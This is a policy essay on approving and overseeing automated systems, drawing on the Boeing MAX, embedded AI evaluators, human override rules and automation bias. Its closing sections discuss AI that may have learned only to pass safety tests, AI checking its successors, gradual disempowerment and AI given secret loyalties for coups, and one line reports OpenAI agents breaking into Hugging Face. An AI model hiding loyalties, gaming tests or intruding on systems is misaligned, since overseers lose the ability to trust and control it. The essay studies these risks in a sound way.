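Each change had an engineering reason. The tail has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. An aircraft approaching a stall slowly doesn't produce a high G-force, so Boeing stopped requiring one for MCAS to activate. Together the changes let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as in the original design and let one broken sensor trigger it. If a pilot corrected the movement, MCAS could act again five seconds later. Indonesian investigators found that the crew of the first aircraft to crash countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

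According to the inspector general, Boeing had presented MCAS as a modest change to an existing system, so the FAA did not concentrate on it. The agency's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers said they did not, and Boeing had not sent them documents describing it. The FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about it either. The House transportation committee's final report on the MAX (2020) records that, within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, believing the software still activated only in those rare fast turns.

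Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers withheld information from him too.

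The House committee also found that some warnings inside Boeing did not reach the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The design relied on pilots reacting within about four seconds. Boeing employees who carried out duties for the FAA knew about the session, but none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey of such employees, 39 per cent of respondents said they had faced "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

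There is still a strong case for delegation. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone in government could. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in 2020 that the system was sound and should be improved rather than replaced. American airlines had also built an excellent safety record under that system. The MAX is therefore weak evidence against delegating routine checks, but much stronger evidence against letting the manufacturer decide which changes the regulator hears about.

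The FAA could have evaluated the design of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that what the FAA knew about the system was scattered among groups that did not talk to each other. The panel thought technical staff with the full details would probably have demanded closer analysis.

The FAA kept its own powers. It could take back any task it had delegated, and in November 2019 it took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. It returned part of that job to Boeing in 2025. The FAA could also ground the fleet. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other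 countries had already done so.

The FAA chose to delegate but did not intend to be ignorant about MCAS. It lost information, as officials did in Robodebt, and for a few months after the first crash it also failed to use a power it plainly had. A 2020 law addresses the loss of information by requiring the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature.

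### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers of advanced AI models have a similar advantage over everyone who has to decide whether to trust those models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised them "employee-like access", after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

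Anthropic has so far gone further. Since October, six staff of METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, have had desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

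Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiners, and they work for an agency that can order the bank to change. Anthropic invited METR, whose main power is to publish.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

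OpenAI signed up four organisations in November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will have six people there for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. METR's work at OpenAI will begin with a single large training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work resembles consultancy more than audit.

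Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, with access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, so at least one group of approvers will have more information than the public.

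| Arrangement | Who pays | What reviewers may see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, though AI companies supply access and computing credits | About what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with three exclusions | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | Anthropic reserves approval over reports by new evaluators |
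| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |

METR states in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its assessments. The Indian Express article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes the approval rights over new evaluators and reports that in early October OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports, and Anthropic said the account was inaccurate for some of its talks. The companies reasonably worry that evaluators who move between laboratories will carry secrets to a competitor, but much of what a company would call a trade secret is also evidence about risk.

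Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. The two groups of FAA staff who needed to know about MCAS illustrate the risk that an assessor who asks only about an agreed topic will never meet the person who knows about a problem. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

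METR's first large report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, but not their main conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would help competitors speed up and so increase the danger. He may be right, but withholding the details means readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is independent and competent.

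The US government has added deadlines without settling any of these terms. Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed on 3 December to each form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and a company that hires its own auditor can influence how thorough the audit is.

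### Choosing between experts

An approver may receive several expert reports that disagree. A novice can't weigh the technical arguments directly, but the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), lists other evidence she can use: how each expert answers the others' objections, how many further experts agree with each one, what credentials each holds, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

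The best evidence on conflicts of interest comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For some plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and checked by a second team that repeated some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the change in funding alone.

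*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. A government could copy the Gujarat design by charging every developer a fee and randomly assigning the evaluators itself, although it would have few to choose from because only a few organisations can currently do the work.

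Track records are useful when someone has compared past predictions with results. Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 political experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and found that the better-known experts tended to be less accurate. Reputation is therefore a poor substitute for such a record. A minister could ask a reviewer to list the last five systems it approved and what went wrong with each, then call the departments that bought them.

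Two reviewers arguing opposite sides can uncover facts that a single neutral reviewer would not look for. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole consider investigators whose reward depends only on the final decision. An investigator who finds good evidence on both sides leaves the decision unchanged and earns nothing, and so has little reason to look for both. If each side has its own advocate, both advocates have a reason to look for evidence. The minister could pay one engineer to argue that the system takes powers away from her department, and let the supplier respond. But two confident advocates can make a question look evenly balanced when the evidence favours one side, as tobacco companies did for years by disputing the harms of smoking.

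Goldman's most useful idea for an approver is that anyone can later check some expert claims. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but she can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Approvers can ask for claims of this kind. An FAA manager who knew little about control software could have asked how far MCAS could move the tail, how many times in a row, and how many sensors had to fail before it did so in error. The original answer to the first question would have been 0.6 degrees. If the manager had required Boeing to report any change to those answers, Boeing would have had to report a new number after the redesign, and the manager could have noticed the change without any expertise.

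### When the experts share a mistake or an interest

A second opinion adds little if both experts rely on the same source. Suppose each reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of noticing that a system has no override. Three reviewers working independently will all miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose all three rely on the supplier's diagram, and one time in ten the diagram shows an override that doesn't exist. They will all miss the problem about 10.7 per cent of the time, and even a hundred more reviewers using the same diagram would not bring that below 10 per cent. The approver would do better to give one reviewer access to the running system.

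The four-second assumption behind the MAX was a shared error of this kind. It came from FAA guidance, so Boeing's engineers and the regulator's started from the same belief about pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the unwanted tail movement without simulating the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, that failure also set off speed and altitude warnings and shook the control column while the crews were trying to work out what was wrong.

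Evaluators can also share interests with the companies they assess. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard for independent assessments called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its conditions at OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard overlooks recent employment at the company under review, past consulting and pending job offers, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't remove the pressure on an evaluator who hopes to be invited back. Bak-Coleman also calls the evaluations clearly captured, but that claim is harder to support because METR published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's pace of development and disclosed the redactions. However, readers see only the reports that evaluators wrote and can't know how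 many questions they decided not to ask.

Longer cooling-off periods and disclosure of donors' holdings would help with conflicts of interest, but not with a mistake that the whole profession makes. To catch that, an approver needs someone with a different kind of knowledge. Caputo points out that public comment on new rules can bring in local knowledge that an agency's experts lack. The minister's most useful reviewer might have been a caseworker from the valley who knew that the road floods. At the FAA, it might have been an ordinary airline pilot, timed in a simulator while responding to a failed sensor with every alarm sounding.

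## Keeping human override and reversal usable

Suppose a caseworker from the valley had reviewed the system before the invented minister signed, and the supplier had added a "continue payment" field as a result. The 312 payments would still be at risk. Before Friday, someone would have to learn that the road was closed and which claimants lived beyond it, and know the rules well enough to recognise a flood as a good reason for missing an appointment. Continuing all the payments would take 26 hours of work at five minutes a file. The caseworkers would have to be free to override the computer without damaging their careers, and the payment module would have to act on the new field.

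A usable override therefore depends on information, competence, time, permission to disagree and a working control. Arthur Sidney argues in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* that a reviewer can satisfy a rule requiring human involvement without having the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system. Manheim and Homewood add that overseers often need instruments, much as a driver needs a speedometer. For the caseworkers, one such instrument might be a count of the cancellations due in each town this week, compared with a normal week, which would have made the valley stand out on Monday.

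### The European Union's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act contains one of the most detailed duties of this kind. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Commission's *Article 26* covers the organisations that use them.

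| Need | What the Act asks for | What the minister's department would need |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output | A list of Friday's cancellations, with reasons |
| Competence | Competence and training | Caseworkers who know which excuses the law accepts |
| Time | "Necessary support", which the Act does not define | Enough staff to open 312 files before payday |
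| Permission to disagree | Authority | No penalty for overriding in good faith |
| A working control | A way to override or reverse any result, and a way to halt the system in a safe state | A field that the payment module obeys, and a way to stop cancellations while payments continue |

The Act does least to ensure that overseers have enough time to review decisions. It leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources, so a department could assign one trained and fully authorised person to oversee thousands of decisions a day. To address automation bias, it requires only that suppliers enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, but people who know about a bias may still have it.

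Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August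 2030 regardless. A ministry that switches on a benefits system in November 2027 could run it unchanged for almost three years before Article 14 applied. Under the same regulation, organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require the human's contribution to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies require of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors pass the blame for harm to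 the staff who signed the results.

Green proposes replacing these policies with institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with their approval.

This rightly puts the burden of proof on the department. Most oversight rules let a department promise that caseworkers will catch mistakes and find out later whether they do, but Green would require it to test this before anyone approved the system. The second stage is less secure because public reviewers have the same verification gap as ministers. The cabinet committee that approved Robodebt, for example, reviewed a justification that was false. Green's first claim, that people can't oversee algorithms,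 is also broader than the evidence on public officials now supports.

### What officials do with a computer's advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not rely on the algorithm more than on the expert in either the first experiment (605 people) or the second (904 people). But in the second, they followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

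The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more cautious. If so, the result may not last. Even if it does, people who trust a computer no more than they trust a human expert may still trust both too much.

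Researchers gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. *‘Just like I thought’* reports that the officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and that explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these might well reject a faulty recommendation, but they would also reject a sound one that contradicted a prejudice, so a fair system would do little to correct an officer's bias.

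The most encouraging evidence comes from real work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child abuse see a computed risk score. For a time, a fault made the system show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners had heard the allegations and could look up the family's records, so they had other information to check the score against.

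Officials also reject good advice. In a randomised experiment, caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered difficult questions about benefits from a set of 770 with expert-verified answers. Those working alone got 49 per cent right. Those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was right 96 to 100 per cent of the time scored 27 percentage points higher, at about 76 per cent. They therefore answered at least a fifth of the questions wrongly despite seeing a correct suggestion. This appears to be the trial with 125 caseworkers that Nava, which builds software for public services, describes in its account of a benefits chatbot.

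*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examines American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on whether to release people before trial. When they did so, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

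Training may make people harder to sway without making them better at telling good advice from bad. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point changed their answers after receiving advice much less often than members of the public did. The cadets responded to how confident the adviser was, but not to whether it was an AI or a human, so a system that is confidently wrong could still mislead them.

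These results conflict less than they seem to. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether an offender would commit another crime. All four studies without evidence of the bias used experts on tasks like their own work, and the evidence was much weaker in the studies that did find it under those conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. Green's pessimism therefore applies better to a hurried clerk with no stake in the answer than to the Allegheny screeners.

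A good result in the first month may not last. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people relied more over time on tools that gave direct answers. When such a tool later made mistakes, its users were worse at noticing even obvious ones.

Design can counter some of this. Romeo and Conti concluded in a 2025 review, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, that the most effective measures make people think critically and verify the output, and that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one that made people decide before they could see the AI's advice. Together these measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so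 a department that chose its interfaces by staff satisfaction would probably reject them.

### Twenty wrong results a day

An invented office shows how much difference each improvement could make. Its system decides 200 cases a day and gets 20 of them wrong. Staff sign every case but really check only a quarter, and when they check a wrong one they spot the mistake 40 per cent of the time. The number they catch is:

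wrong cases × share checked × share spotted = 20 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 2

The other 18 wrong results go out with a human signature.

| Change | Wrong results caught | Wrong results sent out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 18 |
| Spot 80 per cent of mistakes on checking | 4 | 16 |
| Check half the cases | 4 | 16 |
| Check the riskiest quarter, containing 12 of the 20 mistakes | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| Check every case | 8 | 12 |
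| Halve the system's mistakes | 1 | 9 |

Among the changes to the review itself, checking every case helps most, but it takes many more staff. If a real check takes 20 minutes, checking a quarter of the cases takes about 17 hours a day, or just over two full-time staff, while checking all of them takes 67 hours, or about nine staff. Choosing the riskiest cases to check catches more problems than doubling the number of checks does, and it adds almost no work if someone knows where the risks are.

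A second reviewer would catch more mistakes by checking 50 different cases than by checking the same 50 again. Two people working independently on the same cases would together spot 64 per cent of the mistakes in them, or 3.2 a day. If they checked different cases, they would catch 4 a day. Double checks like the EU's make sense when a single mistake is very serious, but otherwise the office should give each reviewer different cases.

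Halving the system's own mistakes helps more than any of these. Nine wrong results then go out, fewer than when staff check everything. The reviewers catch one mistake a day instead of two, so a manager who judged them by mistakes caught would record the improvement as a decline.

Review can help bring about such a repair. Suppose 12 of the 20 mistakes have the same cause, such as a bus route that no longer runs. Staff would catch about one of these a day, and after two weeks their log would contain a dozen similar cases. Someone with the authority to change the rule could then correct it for everyone, including the people whose cases nobody had checked. This requires staff to record why they overrode a result, and somebody to read the log.

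Reviewers can also spoil correct results, which the example has so far ignored. Of the 50 cases they check each day, 45 are correct. If they wrongly change 5 per cent of these, they add 2.25 mistakes a day and remove 2, so the office would be slightly more accurate without them. Review reduces mistakes only if staff wrongly change fewer than about 4.4 per cent of the correct results they check. This limit falls as the system improves, so reviewers have to be more careful. If the system were wrong in only one case in a hundred, the limit would be 0.4 per cent.

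Wrongly stopping a payment can also do more harm than wrongly continuing one. The claimant may lose their home, whereas the department loses money, some of which it may recover. An override that only lets reviewers continue payments limits the harm a bad reviewer can do, and it would have been enough for the flood.

### Stopping a system and rehearsing the stop

Overriding individual cases cannot deal with a system that is going wrong everywhere at once. The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system without undue delay if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but it does not specify who should do so. A department needs to name that person, with a deputy for weekends, and write down what they may stop without asking anyone else. The person also needs to know what state is safe for the system, because stopping a benefits system leaves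 everyone unpaid, even though stopping is usually safe for a factory robot.

In August 2012, staff at the American trading firm Knight Capital had to improvise a response to a software failure. A technician had failed to install new code on one of the firm's eight servers, and that server began to send millions of unwanted orders. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop them. At one point they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. In a 2013 order, the Securities and Exchange Commission put the loss at more than $460 million and criticised the firm for lacking adequate procedures to guide its staff in such an incident.

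An override drill would reveal this kind of weakness at a better time. The department could regularly repeat the test-claimant check from the purchase with a randomly chosen caseworker, and time how long the money takes to arrive. Airports test screeners' attention in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A benefits office could put a few cases with known mistakes into the daily queue to measure the share its staff spot, instead of guessing at 40 per cent. This would also answer Spatola's call to test whether people can still detect failures after long use.

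A shutdown drill is riskier, because real claimants may suffer if it goes badly. Netflix deliberately switches off some of its servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. A department could similarly begin by pausing cancellations in one town on a quiet day, while payments continue and the supplier is on the phone.

### Keeping a way back

Stopping a system is of little use if nobody can do its work. Canada's federal government learned this with Phoenix, the pay system it introduced in 2016. It had already closed pay offices in dozens of departments, cutting about 1,200 pay advisers' jobs and replacing them with roughly 550 staff at a single centre. Managers also cancelled a pilot that would have tried the system in one department first. By mid-2017, about 150,000 public servants were waiting for pay problems to be fixed. The government could not simply return to the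 old process, because the people and offices that had run it were gone.

The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) found that the department's most senior official had relied on the project's own managers, who did not pass on important warnings. An independent reviewer could have evaluated the system's readiness. The official kept formal authority over pay but could no longer in practice return to the old method, apparently without anyone intending it. Phoenix is therefore close to self-displacement, although the government had separately planned to close the pay offices to save money.

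Running the old and new processes side by side would have delayed those savings but kept it possible to return to the old process. A full parallel run is expensive because the department pays for both. After the first few months, a small random sample can serve much of the same purpose. In the invented office of 200 cases a day, experienced staff could decide ten by hand without seeing the computer's answer. After 20 working days they would have decided 200 cases. If the computer disagreed with them on 20, the office could estimate that the two differ on about 10 per cent of all cases, give or take 4 percentage points. Someone would still have to find out whether the staff or the computer was right in each of those 20 cases. The sample also keeps a few staff in practice at deciding cases by hand.

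Staff need to keep practising the work that a system takes over, because skills fade. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found growths that can turn cancerous in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. In *AI and Government Workers*, Shorey (2025) warns that chatbots, transcription tools and automated eligibility checks can erode what a government agency's staff collectively know.

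Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, which means looking at their human expertise, institutional knowledge and means to deliberate. The minister's department could put figures on this by estimating how many people can still calculate a payment by hand, how much of the case record they could read without the supplier's software, and how many days it would take to pay every claimant if the system stopped tonight. Running a drill would let the department base the last figure on experience. If that figure grows from 3 days to 40 over two years, the approval is becoming irrevocable, even though nobody has decided that it should.

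If the approval expired, someone would have to look at these figures before renewing it. The minister might approve the system for two years, after which it would lose its authority unless she signed again. Before signing, she would see the override counts, the results of the last drill and the cost of going back. Legislatures already use expiry clauses for emergency powers. The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 set most of its temporary provisions to expire after two years and let the House of Commons vote on them every six months.

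However, renewal can become a formality. Colorado passed a "sunset" law in 1976 under which its regulatory agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them, and about 35 other states adopted similar laws within a few years. By 1990 around a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. Expiry is also not a credible threat once the old process is gone, because no minister will let an approval lapse if claimants would then go unpaid. The first renewal should therefore come before the department closes its local offices.

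### When removing an override is defensible

Keeping override and reversal usable costs money and can slow decisions down, and the human process it protects may be poor. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites figures showing that, as of 2017, injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for the outcome of a disability appeal, and an estimated 7 per cent died while waiting. It also cites estimated error rates of 20 to 40 per cent in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system, and reports that 44 per cent of refusals of food stamps are incorrect. An agency with a record like that can't assume that human approval makes a decision safer, and an extra check on every case could lengthen the wait.

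Overrides can also treat people unequally. In Kentucky, a risk tool advises judges on whether to release defendants without money bail. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges were more likely to overrule a lenient recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. The Australian government made a similar argument for removing assessors' override in aged care.

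Green accepts that a mostly algorithmic decision can be defensible if the tool is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. The yearly increase in a state pension is a good example, because the law sets the rate, the computer applies it, and a clerk who could change the result would only add mistakes. Speed can also justify automation. Manheim and Homewood cite fuel injector controls, which act too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set the limits in advance. They add that this is sufficient only if the engineers can specify every situation where the limits must hold.

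The minister's rule fails Green's test, because the word "may" in her statute calls for discretion, and nobody could list in advance every good reason for missing an appointment. Even when a decision passes the test, a department should remove the override only after measuring its own staff's overrides and finding that they make results worse. Somebody should keep the authority to stop and change the system, and the approval papers should name the power being removed and who currently holds it. People with unusual cases also need another way to get a different result, and it has to be quick, because a six-month appeal can't replace an override for someone whose rent is due on Friday.

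A department can restrict overrides without banning them. It could let staff change results in one direction only, ask for written reasons, or have a second person approve large changes. It might also reserve the power for people with a good record, like the 10 per cent of judges who improved on the algorithm, but most offices have too little data to identify them. A caseworker who overrides ten results a year and is right about seven may be skilled or lucky, and it could take several years to tell which.

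## When no human reviewer can evaluate the AI

In the example of the invented minister, an engineer could have read the benefits system's specification for her and found the missing override. Suppose her department now replaces the rules module with a large AI model that reads each claimant's whole file and decides whether to pay. No line in the specification covers floods. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and even its developers can't read a rule from them, so they have to give the model cases and see what it does.

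Reviewers can't try every case. OpenAI acknowledges this in *How we measure alignment* and says it relies on narrower tests and on watching its models at work. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught a model only to do well on the safety tests.

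Even if nobody understood the model, the department would still have some of its checks. It could use a test claimant to find out whether the caseworkers' override works, because the override acts on the payment module, which comes after the model. It would be much harder to find out which of the model's decisions need overriding, or what the model would do in a situation nobody has tried.

### AI that builds and checks its successor

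Developers increasingly use AI to make the next AI. Inc. Russia describes a letter that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sent to the prime minister on 30 November 2026. The article reports that in August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

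The institute worries that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. A mistake those systems miss can then affect the next generation of models, which will help build and check the one after. The institute accepts that this is conjecture. Shortages of computing power and data might slow the process, and many of the institute's figures come from the developers.

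Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A government that buys such a model depends on the judgement of a company that itself depends partly on AI.

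### A long series of sensible handovers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI trying to seize it. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because they have always needed human work.

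As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Losses of economic influence also spread to politics, because a company that profits from automation can spend the money lobbying for rules that favour more automation. Eventually, people might be unable to control resources or influence decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues think could threaten human survival.

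States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that lived off taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to them. Political scientists have looked for a similar effect in countries that live off oil. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such general tendency. This evidence is mixed, and it comes from countries that still needed civil servants and soldiers.

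Each decision to hand work to an AI system might pass a careful review. A minister automates payments because the new system makes fewer mistakes, the tax office does the same, and a parliamentary committee starts using AI to summarise what both departments send it. Before automation, clerks who thought it was cruel to cancel someone's payments could refuse to do it, and enough refusals would have reached the newspapers. The documents approving each system don't list this as a power because no single official holds it.

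Kulveit and colleagues rely heavily on the argument that those who keep humans in charge lose to competitors who don't. This is convincing for trading firms and rival armies. A benefits office has no competitor that could put it out of business, so it has more freedom to keep its clerks, although a finance ministry looking for savings may push it to replace them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technical progress.

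### Loyalty to one leader or to the maker

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) concerns a faster and more deliberate loss. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted to end it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the public's resistance and the half-hearted way soldiers and police had carried out their orders.

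Forethought argues that AI more capable than human experts could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone inside an AI company could give systems a secret loyalty that the systems would hide until an army or a ministry was using them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or design weapons. All three would require AI much more capable than any that existed when Forethought wrote in April 2025, and the first two would also require institutions to adopt it.

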